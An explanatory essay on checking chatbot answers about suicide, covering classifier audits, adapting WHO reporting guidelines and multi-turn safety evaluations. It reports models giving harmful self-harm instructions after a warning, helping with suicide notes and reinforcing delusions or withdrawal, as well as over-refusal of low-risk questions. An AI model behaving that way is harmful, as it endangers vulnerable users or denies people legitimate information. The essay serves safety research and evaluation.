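All of these tests used prepared material. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash and helped to fund a fifth author's research.

Ash has two layers of protection. The model that writes the answers was trained to recognise risk and give details of crisis services. Separately, a classifier checks what the user writes. A fast program flags messages liberally, then a slower language model confirms or rejects each flag. A confirmed flag brings up a banner with crisis resources and puts the chatbot under closer monitoring for up to five exchanges. The classifier doesn't check the chatbot's answers, so it isn't a second reader in the editorial sense, but the audit shows how each layer can catch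 risks the other misses.

The researchers had another language model read every conversation four times and flag any that seemed to involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists then read the flagged conversations that the classifier had missed and confirmed 80. In 77 of those 80, the chatbot had given details of crisis services anyway. In the other three, all about self-harm without suicidal intent, the user received none.

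The chatbot thus made up for a classifier that missed a fair number of cases. The classifier caught 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged. Even if all 456 were genuine, it found only about 85 per cent of the genuine cases in the audit.

False alarms were a problem even on this scale. For the first 10,000 conversations, from September 2025, the psychologists reviewed every conversation that the judge had flagged at least once and the classifier had missed. Of these 276 conversations, 231 did not involve suicide or self-harm. The psychologists couldn't sustain that workload, so for the December conversations the researchers required three flags out of four before sending one for review. That left 68 to review, of which 33 were false alarms.

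Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the judge or the classifier had labelled them. They found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, along with five others, so 55 per cent of its flags were correct. Because there were only six such cases, the judge's detection rate in general could be as low as 54 per cent.

In that sample, 1 per cent of conversations were risky, a much higher share than the 0.05 per cent OpenAI estimates for messages. If the judge made errors at the same rate on ChatGPT's messages, the formula implies that about 6 per cent of its flags would be correct. A developer therefore can't assume that a success rate from a specialised chatbot will hold for a general one.

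The audit also checked only whether users received crisis resources, not the rest of the answer. It covered only people who had agreed to share their conversations for research, who may differ from other users. Still, Slingshot AI tested its safeguards against clinicians' judgements of real conversations, which is a more demanding test than having a program grade invented ones.

### Would a second reader share the writer's blind spots?

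One Ash user had made up a private code for talking about self-harm. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier detected nothing, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and gave details of crisis services. The two layers complemented each other here because they worked in different ways.

A developer could run the same model twice, once to write the answer and once to check it. The second run has some advantages, since it gets different instructions, can read the finished answer and doesn't have to keep the conversation going. But both runs rely on the same training, so if the model misses a hint of suicidal thinking when it writes, it will probably miss it again when it checks.

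Checking answers with another company's model should help, though perhaps less than expected. The three models in McBain's study came from three companies, and all were too lenient. A developer who used one to check another might have approved many replies that the experts would have marked down.

The studies of news articles give conflicting evidence on how alike models are. In the first, the two models' agreement with each other was only 0.68, lower than either model's agreement with the students. The second study's results section reports agreement of 0.81 between the two models, higher than between the human raters, but its abstract gives 0.81 as the agreement between the models' combined ratings and people's.

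Checking an answer independently of the model that writes it also costs money. The first stage of Anthropic's 2026 system is cheap partly because it uses signals from inside that model. Those signals can reveal a danger that the wording hides, but probably not one that the model hasn't detected.

Training a checker on different material from the chatbot's is one way to make it more independent. Slingshot AI trained its classifier on real use of Ash instead of examples developers invented, so the training data showed how distressed people write. Clinicians who had no part in training the chatbot could also write the checker's rules and test cases.

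The checker could have information that the writer lacks, such as a longer history of the user's conversations. OpenAI's safety summaries, which give the chatbot notes on earlier signs of danger, could also be given to a checker. But a model writes those notes, and they scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's tests. If the writer and the checker both relied on a mistaken note, they could make the same mistake.

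Whether a check is independent also depends on who controls it. A network's standards editor is independent partly because they don't work for the producer. If the team responsible for a chatbot's popularity can lower the checker's threshold, changing the software won't make the check independent.

A developer can measure how much a checker adds by collecting the model's answers that clinicians consider bad and counting how many the checker catches. The answers need to come from the same model because a checker might catch 99 per cent of bad answers in a general test but only half of the ones this model tends to write.

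The Ash audit comes close to such a measurement. In genuine cases that the classifier missed, the chatbot failed to give crisis resources about 4 per cent of the time (three out of 80). If it failed about as often in cases the classifier caught, the two layers' mistakes would be independent, but if it failed less often in those, the layers would tend to miss the same cases. The audit can't show which is true, because the psychologists' main review left out the 456 conversations that the classifier had caught.

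## Which suicide-reporting rules suit an answer to one person?

Any checker, human or program, needs a standard to apply. The WHO guidelines on reporting suicide are an obvious candidate, since language models can already grade news articles against them. But the guidelines are meant for people telling a story to a large audience, and a chatbot is usually answering one person's question. The rules about headlines and front pages don't apply to its answers, and no rule covers whether to ask the user if they are safe.

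Which rules are worth keeping depends on how each one prevents harm.

### Imitation and information

News coverage of a suicide can endanger readers by leading them to imitate the death or by giving them practical information. *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism* divides the usual advice to journalists along similar lines, separating information about the method and place from anything that helps readers identify with the person who died, and from the prominence of the story.

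Researchers can measure imitation only when news of a suicide reaches a large audience. After a famous person's suicide, millions of people hear the news, and a small number of them are vulnerable. But practical information can help a single reader carry out a plan, even if they have never heard of anyone else's death.

News reports often do both at once, so death statistics rarely show the two effects separately. A best-selling American book from 1991 comes closer to showing the effect of information alone. It recommended particular methods to people with terminal illnesses, and its influence didn't depend on a celebrity's death. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993), in the New England Journal of Medicine, examined suicides in New York City in the year after the book came out. Deaths by one of the recommended methods rose substantially, but deaths by other methods and the overall suicide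 rate did not change significantly.

A national follow-up in the American Journal of Psychiatry (1994) found the same pattern. Between 1990 and 1991, deaths by one recommended method rose from 334 to 437, and deaths by the other from 3,143 to 3,314. The total number of suicides did not change, and the study couldn't prove that the book had caused the increases.

The simplest explanation is that the book changed the method some people used without changing the number who died. That wouldn't make the information harmless. The two increases add up to 274 deaths, when the country had about 30,000 suicides a year. Even if all 274 people would otherwise have lived, the total would have risen by less than 1 per cent, which ordinary yearly variation could hide. The method also matters because a person who would have survived an attempt by one method may not survive an attempt by another.

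Elsewhere, information about a method may have increased the total number of suicides. *Suicide Methods in Asia* describes how the press and the internet spread knowledge of a little-known method. The people who used it differed from those who used other methods, so some of them might not otherwise have died by suicide. But the coverage also included images and ideas that made the method seem attractive, so information was not the only influence.

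Cheng, Chen and Yip (2017), in *Media effects on suicide methods*, note a pattern in earlier research that fits the idea of two routes. Reports of a new method tend to be followed by more suicides using it, but reports of a familiar method seem to have this effect only when a celebrity has died. A report of a familiar method tells readers little new, so the fame of the person who died probably matters more.

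For a chatbot, practical information is the greater worry. It does harm even when only one person reads it, and a chatbot's user, unlike a newspaper reader, can ask for whatever the first answer left out. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* lists exposure to information about methods among its concerns.

Imitation is still a risk, though. In the days after a celebrity's suicide, many people may ask the same chatbot about it, and its answers together amount to a kind of news coverage. A private conversation can also lead a user to identify with the person who died. If the user has described their troubles, the chatbot could compare them with that person's more precisely than any newspaper profile could.

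### The 14 recommendations, one by one

The table sorts the WHO recommendations by whether their purpose still applies when the audience is one person. These are judgements about each rule's purpose, not results from trials with chatbot users.

| Recommendation | In a chatbot's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Say where to seek help | Changes | The service must suit the user's country and situation, and the rest of the answer must help too |
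| Give facts about suicide and prevention | Carries over | Accurate facts are as useful to one reader as to many |
| Report stories of coping | Changes | The chatbot can ask what has helped this user before, as well as describing what helped others |
| Take particular care with celebrity suicides | Carries over | Many people ask about the same death in the same few days |
| Take care when interviewing bereaved or suicidal people | Changes | The chatbot isn't gathering a story, but the user may be bereaved or suicidal, and clumsy questions can hurt |
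| Recognise the effect on media professionals | No counterpart | No journalist writes the answer, though staff who review flagged conversations need similar protection |
| Avoid top placement and repetition | No counterpart | A private answer has no front page, and the user usually raised the subject |
| Leave out the method | Carries over | This is practical information, and the user can ask for more of it |
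| Leave out the place | Carries over | A location can also help someone carry out a plan |
| Avoid sensational, romantic or normalising language | Carries over | One person can come to see suicide as a solution without any publicity |
| Avoid single-cause explanations | Carries over | A simple cause can deepen a relative's guilt or make the user's own problem seem a reason to die |
| Avoid sensational headlines | No counterpart | Answers don't compete for attention on a page |
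| Leave out photographs, recordings and links | Changes | The chatbot may link to pages that contain harmful material, so a checker has to consider those too |
| Leave out details of suicide notes | Changes | A user may ask for help writing a note, which the chatbot should decline and treat as a sign of danger |

Four of the eight "don'ts" apply to chatbots unchanged, but only two of the six "dos". Most of the don'ts concern material that is dangerous wherever it appears. The dos tell a journalist what to add to a story, whereas a chatbot has to respond to what a person has just said.

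Even the rule on methods needs some adjustment. Editors who mention a method usually do so because the public has some interest in knowing what happened, but a private answer doesn't inform the public. The best reason for a chatbot to mention a method is that the user already has, perhaps because a relative died that way. The chatbot can acknowledge what the user said without adding to it.

The list doesn't cover how to listen, what to ask or how to end a conversation, because journalists don't talk with their readers. Advice for people who write to one another is a better source on those skills. *chatsafe 2.0. Updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online* (2023), for instance, covers online communities concerned with suicide and how to communicate about someone who has died.

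### One question from three people

Suppose three people ask a chatbot how long death by a particular method takes. One is a reporter checking a police statement, one lost her brother to suicide last month, and one is thinking of suicide.

A newspaper editor doesn't need to know who will read that detail. Some readers will be at risk, so the editor leaves it out for everyone. Withholding it from all three is a sensible default for the chatbot too.

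The reporter loses little, because the guidelines would keep the detail out of the article anyway, and a coroner or forensic pathologist is a better source for checking a police statement. The chatbot can suggest asking one, and can help the reporter describe the death in general terms.

The sister may really be asking whether her brother suffered. A general figure wouldn't answer that, because the chatbot doesn't know what happened to him. Giving her only a refusal and a telephone number would follow the news rule but treat her badly. The chatbot can instead admit that it doesn't know and suggest that she ask the coroner or the doctor who examined him, if she wants to know. It should also ask how she is coping, because people bereaved by suicide have a higher risk of suicide themselves.

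A person thinking of suicide needs the chatbot to notice the danger and ask about it directly. They may then need help getting through the next few hours and reaching someone they trust. A long factual answer with only the dangerous detail removed would not address why they asked.

The chatbot can use the news rule to decide what to leave out for all three people, but not to work out which of them is asking or what else to say. The user's own account only partly shows who is asking. In *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note that adolescents often seek advice by describing their own trouble as a friend's. They therefore wrote their test questions as if the user were worried about a friend.

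Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can ask why someone wants to know. Answering would take the reporter a few seconds, and the sister might be glad to be asked. The user's answer should change what support the chatbot offers and how it speaks, but it shouldn't be grounds for giving details of a method. Otherwise the user's safety would depend on a claim the chatbot can't check.

A wrong guess about who is asking does less harm if the chatbot leaves out the dangerous detail whatever the user says. If it mistook a suicidal person for a reporter, it would give them advice about coroners, which is unhelpful but not dangerous. Adding a sentence that offers support to anyone who asks such a question would reduce the harm further.

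Many factual questions need none of this. The national suicide rate, for example, wouldn't help someone plan an attempt, so a chatbot can give it to all three people. Treating every mention of suicide as an emergency also does harm.

### Can chatbots tell which questions are risky?

McBain and colleagues examined this in a second study, published in August 2025. They wrote 30 questions about suicide, and clinicians rated the risk of answering each one directly on a five-level scale from very low to very high. Asking which American state has the highest suicide rate counted as low risk, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide, new study finds*. In October 2024 the researchers put each question 100 times to each of three models, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and classed the 9,000 answers as direct or indirect. An indirect answer might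 decline the question or refer the user to a helpline.

The models handled the lowest-risk and highest-risk questions well. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, report that ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and that none of the three models answered the very-high-risk ones. For questions between those levels, the clinicians' risk ratings made no statistically significant difference to whether a model answered. ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some questions about how deadly particular methods are.

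The models also differed greatly in how often they answered directly. Claude's odds of doing so were about twice ChatGPT's, while Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. Deflecting may protect a person at risk, but Gemini also deflected many questions that the reporter or the sister might reasonably ask.

Elbarbary and colleagues describe another study that found a similar problem. Older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini assessed the danger to fictional military veterans and compared poorly with mental health professionals. Taken together, the models underrated the most urgent cases and overrated the least urgent. One of them, GPT-4o, recommended hospital for every veteran.

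Petrova (2025), in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*, notes three limits of McBain's test: each question stood alone, the panel of clinicians was small, and some refusals may have been reactions to particular words. The classification also records only whether the chatbot answered, not how good the answer was. A direct answer to a medium-risk question could be what a worried friend needs. Like the chatbot, the clinicians had to assess each question without knowing who was asking.

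Stamatis and colleagues later put the same questions to newer OpenAI models. All three models answered every very-low-risk question directly, and between 89 and 93 per cent of the low-risk ones on average. They varied more as the risk increased:

| Clinicians' rating | GPT-5, direct answers | GPT-5.1, direct answers | GPT-5.2, direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium risk | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| High risk | 34% | 79% | 56% |
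| Very high risk | 0% | 14% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 answered directly steadily less often as the risk rose, unlike the 2024 models. Its successor, GPT-5.1, answered high-risk questions directly more often than medium-risk ones. It answered very-high-risk questions directly 14 per cent of the time, almost entirely because of one question that it answered directly 81 per cent of the time. There were only five high-risk and six very-high-risk questions, so one question can change the averages considerably. The models also ran without ChatGPT's other safeguards. Still, a developer can't assume that a new version will be as careful as the last.

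The researchers' own chatbot, Ash, never answered a high-risk question directly. But it directly answered only 5 per cent of the very-low-risk questions, compared with 18 per cent of the medium-risk ones. Its good score on dangerous questions therefore comes partly from generally avoiding direct answers, and is weak evidence that it can tell which questions are dangerous.

### An audit of 2,046 messages

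McBain's questions were short and tidy. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) instead used messages from 12 public collections, which included counselling transcripts, support forums and invented conversations. The test used 2,046 messages drawn at random from about 239,000. A language model classified about 60 per cent as showing no crisis, 380 as concerning suicidal thoughts and 139 as concerning self-harm.

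The researchers sent each message three times to five models. GPT-4o mini then scored every answer from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), following a guide written by a team that included psychologists, mental health practitioners and people with experience of mental illness. The table shows how often each model's answers received the lowest score:

| Model | Harmful answers, all messages | Harmful answers, self-harm messages |
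|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | 1.2% at most |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The overall rates look reassuring mainly because most of the messages were harmless. For messages about suicidal thoughts, 6.4 per cent of Grok's answers were harmful (about 73 of 1,140), compared with 0.35 per cent of GPT-5 nano's (about 4 of 1,140). These models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what people receive now, but they show how much depends on the developer.

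GPT-4o mini was an imperfect judge. Its scores were within one point of a human expert's 84 per cent of the time, while two human experts' scores were that close 95 per cent of the time. It also scored its own answers, but it doesn't seem to have favoured them, since it gave them the lowest average of the five models.

When a user asked for information without mentioning any distress, all five models were more likely to reply with neutral facts, or even instructions, without asking whether the person was safe. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that models could do this even when they were able to label the same message as a sign of crisis, so recognising danger evidently doesn't ensure a safe reply. A developer could have a separate program label messages and then hold answers to those labelled as a crisis to a stricter standard, instead of relying on the model that writes the answer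 to do both.

The worst answers from Grok and Llama often began with a warning or a suggestion to see a professional, then gave detailed instructions. A checker that looked only for a warning or a helpline would have approved them, so an editor would have had to read to the end to catch the instructions.

### What does a helpline number achieve?

A test can easily check whether an answer contains a crisis number. The effect of the number is much harder to measure.

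Studies of news and music seldom separate the effect of a helpline number from that of the story around it. Hawley and colleagues cite Logic's song as an example of the Papageno effect, but the song gave a helpline number and told a story of someone who came through a crisis, so the number alone might have had much less effect.

Search engines offer a better test, because they place a helpline notice above results they would show anyway. In *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019) studied searches about suicide in the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan, mainly using Bing data from November 2016 to August 2017. Google showed notices in all four places at the time, but Bing showed them only in the United States and Britain, so the researchers could compare people who were likely to see a notice with people who weren't.

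Among people who clicked on a notice, 38.6 per cent searched for suicide again, compared with 40.1 per cent of those who didn't click, a gap that chance could easily explain. The notices didn't lead to more searches for methods either, so they seem to have done no harm.

The notices may still have helped. Someone can call the number on the screen without clicking on anything, and search records don't include phone calls. Many people who search for suicide are students, relatives or journalists, so the average could hide a real effect on the few who are in danger. Cheng and Yom-Tov recommend keeping the notices but doing more about the results underneath. People who saw a larger share of pages discouraging suicide were more likely to search for prevention later. They were also very slightly more likely to search for methods, as were people who saw more pages of other kinds about suicide.

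Tests of chatbots mostly record whether a crisis line's number appeared, not whether anyone called it. By that measure, chatbots have improved. In March 2023, Campbell and colleagues found that only one of three chatbots mentioned the American 988 line. By the summer of 2024, chatbots displayed the number much more prominently.

An American crisis number is no use to someone in Spain. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues ran their audit outside the United States, but the models often listed American services. The models received only the text of each message, so they had no information about the user's location. Their replies could still have included a question about the user's country or a note of which country the number was for. The researchers also warn that a number may be out of date or made up. Someone who works up the courage to call and finds that the line doesn't exist may not try again.

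Even with a correct number, a person in crisis has to be willing to call, get through, and cope until someone answers. A safety plan covers more of this. It usually lists the person's own warning signs, things that have helped before, people they can contact, ways to make their surroundings safer, and crisis services. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues want chatbots to ask whether the user already has such a plan, help them recall it or make one, and suggest steps for the next hour or day. They also want the chatbot to ask later whether its earlier advice helped. Their team includes practitioners, but the audit didn't test whether these recommendations work.

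The audit did show what a reply can look like when it offers a referral and little else. GPT-4o mini often said it was sorry, told the user it couldn't provide the help they needed, and recommended a professional. Such replies typically scored 3 out of 5. About 27 per cent of its answers to messages about suicidal thoughts fell in the middle band of scores, a much larger share than for the other models. The answers contained nothing dangerous, but the researchers thought they might discourage people from asking for help again.

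Developers who reward any answer that contains a helpline could encourage answers that sound like emergency notices. Stamatis and colleagues warn that judging safety by the presence of a crisis line can be misleading, because someone may be talking about a suicide attempt from years ago and need a conversation about it. A separate banner, like Ash's, lets the developer show the number freely without making every answer sound like an emergency notice.

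### When the user plans to publish the answer

When a user asks a chatbot for a news report, a short story or a social media post, they may publish it, so the reporting guidelines apply again, including the ones on headlines and repetition. The chatbot's role is then close to a reporter's, and a checker can judge its text much as an editor would.

There is little evidence on how well chatbots do this. A conference abstract, *Evaluating the Quality of Suicide-Related Narratives Generated by Large Language Models (LLMs)*, describes a plan to collect 825 texts from GPT-4, Grok and the Chinese chatbot ERNIE. The researchers would give each chatbot 11 prompts in each of five styles, from broadsheet news to teenage fiction, and repeat each request five times.

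The abstract reports only a pilot of 100 requests to GPT-4. The researchers excluded 78 responses, mostly because GPT-4 had refused to write the text, and analysed 32, though these figures add up to 110. All 32 contained a message of hope, and 23 described alternatives to suicide. The most common fault, found in 11, was calling suicide an epidemic or a growing crisis.

That is far better than most newspapers do on hope and alternatives. But the requests GPT-4 fulfilled were mainly for news reports and social media posts, so the pilot provides very little evidence about its fiction. The full results for the three chatbots don't appear to have been published.

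## What does checking single answers miss in a long conversation?

An editor reads a finished text, which won't change in response to what its readers say. A chatbot's answer is one turn in a conversation, and the user's reply becomes part of the input for the chatbot's next answer.

Someone with depression might tell a chatbot that seeing friends has become exhausting, and the chatbot might reply that it makes sense to need some rest. The person feels understood and cancels another evening out. The next day they return feeling more hopeless, and the chatbot again replies that this is understandable. An editor reviewing either answer on its own might approve it. But after three weeks, the person has read many times that withdrawing is reasonable and has had less and less contact with anyone who might disagree.

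*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes loops in which replies that would help most people reinforce whatever keeps a particular person unwell. Repetition alone can cause harm. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may ask whether a surface is contaminated, feel better when the chatbot reassures them, and soon need to ask again, even if every reassurance is accurate.

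Chatbots are prone to such loops partly because a model tends to stay consistent with its earlier answers, so once it has agreed with a user several times, it is likely to agree again. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that post-training also reinforces supportive behavior such as validation, which suits most users but not all. Dohnány et al. argue that a chatbot's tendencies and a user's biases can reinforce each other, while the user grows more attached to the chatbot and more isolated from other people.

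Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules. In 2023, Microsoft temporarily limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after long ones strayed from the intended tone.

### Three tests of whole conversations

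Most of the tests in earlier sections gave a chatbot one message and graded one answer. Three evaluations from 2026 graded conversations instead. Weilnhammer and colleagues built SIM-VAIL. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, ran a much larger study. Belli, Bentley and colleagues, most of whom work for the mental health company Spring Health, presented the third in *VERA-MH* (2026).

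In all three, one language model plays a user in distress and another judges the conversation. Belli and colleagues considered having people pretend to be users, but this raises ethical questions and costs too much to do on a large scale.

| | SIM-VAIL | Transluce | VERA-MH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 30 | 157 | 100 |
| Chatbots | 9 models | 77 model variants | 4 models |
| Conversations | 810 | Over 50,000 | 200 for each model |
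| Length | Up to 10 exchanges | About 20 messages on average | Up to 30 turns |
| What the judge grades | 13 mental health risks | 14 behaviours | 5 parts of a safe response to suicide risk |

### How risk builds up over ten exchanges

Weilnhammer and colleagues created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, including depression and mania, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance, permission to do something risky, or admiration for their suffering. Each simulated user talked to each chatbot three times. They did not let these users ask directly for instructions on self-harm, so a chatbot couldn't pass just by refusing forbidden requests.

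The judge scored the answers from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour, and scores tended to rise as conversations went on. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some got steadily worse, some went wrong soon after the first exchange and stayed that way, and some recovered. The rise was steeper for users with mania or psychosis than for those with depression. But when depressed users presented their suffering as admirable, the chatbots did more to enable self-harm.

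Newer models were safer than older ones, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest. In 518 conversations, at least one answer scored 7 or more and the conversation then continued. Only two of these involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the other eight chatbots averaged about 65 each, out of 90 conversations per chatbot.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have had an advantage because it also played the users and served as a judge. In the *Peer Review File* for the published version of the study, a reviewer commented that Claude seemed to rate its own answers more leniently than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did. Still, the judge models from the two companies agreed closely on the scores overall.

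In an experiment described in the same file, researchers took the first answer in each conversation that scored 7 or more, had a model rewrite it more safely, and let the conversation continue. The simulated user still had instructions to keep pushing. The chatbot's next answer scored 0.68 points lower than in a matching conversation that continued from the original answer, and five exchanges after the rewrite the difference was 0.42 points. These effects are small on a ten-point scale, but they show that correcting one answer can improve later, uncorrected ones. The researchers replaced the bad answer with a better one, so a checker that can only block answers might not have the same effect.

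These results are a strong argument against testing chatbots only with isolated messages, but a weaker one against checking each answer as a conversation goes along. The judge apparently scored each exchange without reading the rest, and the average of those scores correlated closely (0.87) with its score for the whole conversation. A checker that read only the latest message and answer would therefore have noticed much of the trouble, though it would do worse with loops in which every exchange looks fine on its own.

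People also find it hard to judge an exchange out of context. The researchers asked 27 doctors to rate single exchanges, usually without the earlier conversation. The doctors mostly found the simulated users realistic, but their safety ratings correlated only modestly with each other's (0.41) and slightly better with the automated judge's (0.49). Clinicians who used VERA-MH's detailed questions to rate whole conversations had an agreement of 0.77. That figure measures agreement differently from the doctors' correlations, and the detailed questions probably explain part of the gap.

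SIM-VAIL is a stress test, and the University of Oxford, which helped lead the work, warns against treating its results as the rate of bad answers in ordinary use. The test also covers only ten exchanges. As one reviewer pointed out, some users have exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, and a test this short can't show what happens after the first few hundred.

### What newer models still get wrong

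Transluce published its results on 31 August 2026. It tested models released between May 2024 and July 2026, so it could compare several generations using the same simulated users. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours. Half of these have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the effects of the rest are less clear.

OpenAI and Anthropic also helped make the simulated users more realistic. According to Axios' *Study*, they looked for patterns in real conversations and gave Transluce anonymous summaries, not the conversations themselves.

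Transluce found that recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they put users in touch with human support more often than older models did. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when the details suggested it might be about the user. They also sometimes helped write farewell notes to loved ones.

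A check of single answers can miss warning signs in writing tasks. Suppose a user spends an hour describing a divorce and a growing sense of hopelessness, then asks for a short story about a man in the same situation who decides to die. The story may mention no method and contain nothing that a classifier would block. A second reader would have to compare it with the earlier conversation to notice that the man has the user's job, children and divorce.

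The new models also give more mixed answers. Axios reports that a model may encourage someone to seek support while still supplying the harmful material they asked for. This is some progress, because older models were more likely to supply it without expressing concern.

Transluce also found that, apart from the crisis banners, models were not generally safer in the companies' own chatbot apps than when outside developers used them directly. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's September results, in which the claude.ai instructions considerably raised scores in its conversation tests. The instructions may work best on the kinds of conversation in Anthropic's tests, or the two studies may have measured different behaviours.

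Other tests in 2026 found similar weaknesses. The company Mpathic tested six major models and found that they mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but had trouble when the signs were subtle or emerged over a long conversation, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, reports on a study by the company Scale AI in which models recognised a user's distress but failed to refer them to help in about 35 per cent of test conversations. This was most common in longer conversations, where models tended to offer sympathy instead. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, also reports that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer people. These findings are consistent with Transluce's, since referrals can become more common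 and still be missing from many conversations.

However, Slashdot's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User To Test Chatbot Safety* describes a study in which the safer models became more cautious the longer a conversation with a delusional user went on. A long conversation gives a model more evidence that something is wrong, but also more of its own agreeable replies to imitate. Which matters more seems to depend on how the developer trained the model.

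### How to grade a conversation about suicide

VERA-MH covers only suicide risk, but its method is the closest of the three to an editor's checklist. Of its 100 users, all simulated, 30 each are at high, medium and low risk of suicide, and the other ten, at no risk, serve as a comparison. The simulated users differ in how readily they disclose suicidal thoughts, so a chatbot sometimes has to notice a passing remark late in the conversation. They can end a conversation that isn't helping, and many do so in apparent frustration.

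The judge then works through up to 35 questions about the conversation, most of them answered yes or no, which cover whether the chatbot:

- noticed signs of possible risk
- asked follow-up questions to find out whether the person was thinking about suicide
- guided the person towards human help when they needed it
- was supportive in a suitable way
- was clear about the limits of AI and avoided encouraging harmful behaviour

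For each part, the judge checks for the most serious faults first. The chatbot gets the top rating only if the judge finds none of them. A low rating points to a particular fault, so a developer knows what to fix, as a reporter does after reading a copy editor's queries. In earlier versions, the judge read all the criteria at once and gave a rating, and nobody could tell exactly why it had chosen that rating.

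The judge reads whole conversations, so it can catch a fault that no single answer contains. Belli and colleagues give the example of a reply that is safe once but becomes unsafe if the chatbot keeps repeating it without addressing the risk. The judge can also grade real conversations, so a developer could run it on a weekly sample.

VERA-MH evaluates each conversation separately, so it can't detect a decline over several weeks and dozens of chats. It also leaves out banners and any human review, so it tests the model rather than the whole system.

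### Two accounts of the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The family and the company describe his conversations with ChatGPT very differently, and the accounts below are claims from the lawsuit, not court findings.

Adam Raine's parents say in their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), that he began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for schoolwork such as geometry, chemistry and Spanish. By late autumn he was telling it about loneliness and the deaths of his grandmother and his dog, and in December he told it that he had thought about suicide. They allege that ChatGPT kept him talking instead of directing him to other people, and that it came between him and his relatives.

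The family also alleges that over the following months ChatGPT gave him detailed information about suicide methods, sometimes adding crisis resources that the complaint calls "perfunctory". They say ChatGPT identified a medical emergency from photographs he uploaded but continued the conversation, and later offered to draft a suicide note. They claim that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline but never stopped it.

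In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI called his death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors going back several years before he first used it.

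Both sides could be right about the referrals. The family acknowledges in its complaint that some of the answers it objects to included crisis resources, and Transluce later found the same mixture in its simulations. A test that only checked each answer for a referral would have passed many of ChatGPT's answers, whatever else they contained.

The first referral may have been just what was needed. But if OpenAI's count is correct, by the twentieth the most important fact about the conversation was that the first 19 had not been enough, and a reader of single answers couldn't have seen that. A person in ChatGPT's place could have asked what happened when he tried to get help, or what was stopping him, and then tried something else.

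### How crisis lines keep a live conversation safe

Crisis line counsellors have talked to suicidal people for decades without anyone approving each sentence. A counsellor can't wait for an editor while a caller is crying, so the safeguards have to work before, during and after the call.

Before taking calls alone, new counsellors usually practise with role-play, listen to experienced colleagues and answer some calls while a trainer listens. They also learn a structured way to ask about suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz describe two widely used examples. The Columbia scale starts with whether someone has wished to be dead and progresses to whether they have a plan and intend to act on it, so different professionals can describe the danger in the same terms. "Question, Persuade, Refer" is simple enough to teach to the public, who learn to ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept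 help and connect them with it.

A counsellor who is unsure during a call can consult a supervisor. If the danger seems immediate, the helpline may call emergency services. Supervisors also listen to some calls, live or recorded, and use them to coach staff.

In a study published in 2007, Brian Mishara and colleagues monitored 2,611 calls to 14 American crisis centres in the same way to find out how well this works. Counsellors asked about suicidal thoughts in only about half of the 1,431 calls from people in crisis, although asking is a central part of the job. Callers tended to do better when the counsellor showed empathy and respect and worked with them on the problem. Active listening, such as repeating back what a caller had said, was not clearly linked to how callers felt by the end. Chatbots are very good at repeating back what a user has said, but this finding suggests that doing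 so may not help users in crisis feel better.

Training counsellors can help callers. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2013) studied a two-day suicide intervention course given in random order to 17 centres in the American crisis line network. Monitors listened to 1,507 calls from suicidal people. Callers who spoke to trained counsellors seemed less depressed, less overwhelmed, less suicidal and more hopeful by the end. But the trained counsellors did not assess the risk of suicide any more thoroughly. The monitors judged only how callers sounded during the call, so the study can't show whether the training prevented deaths.

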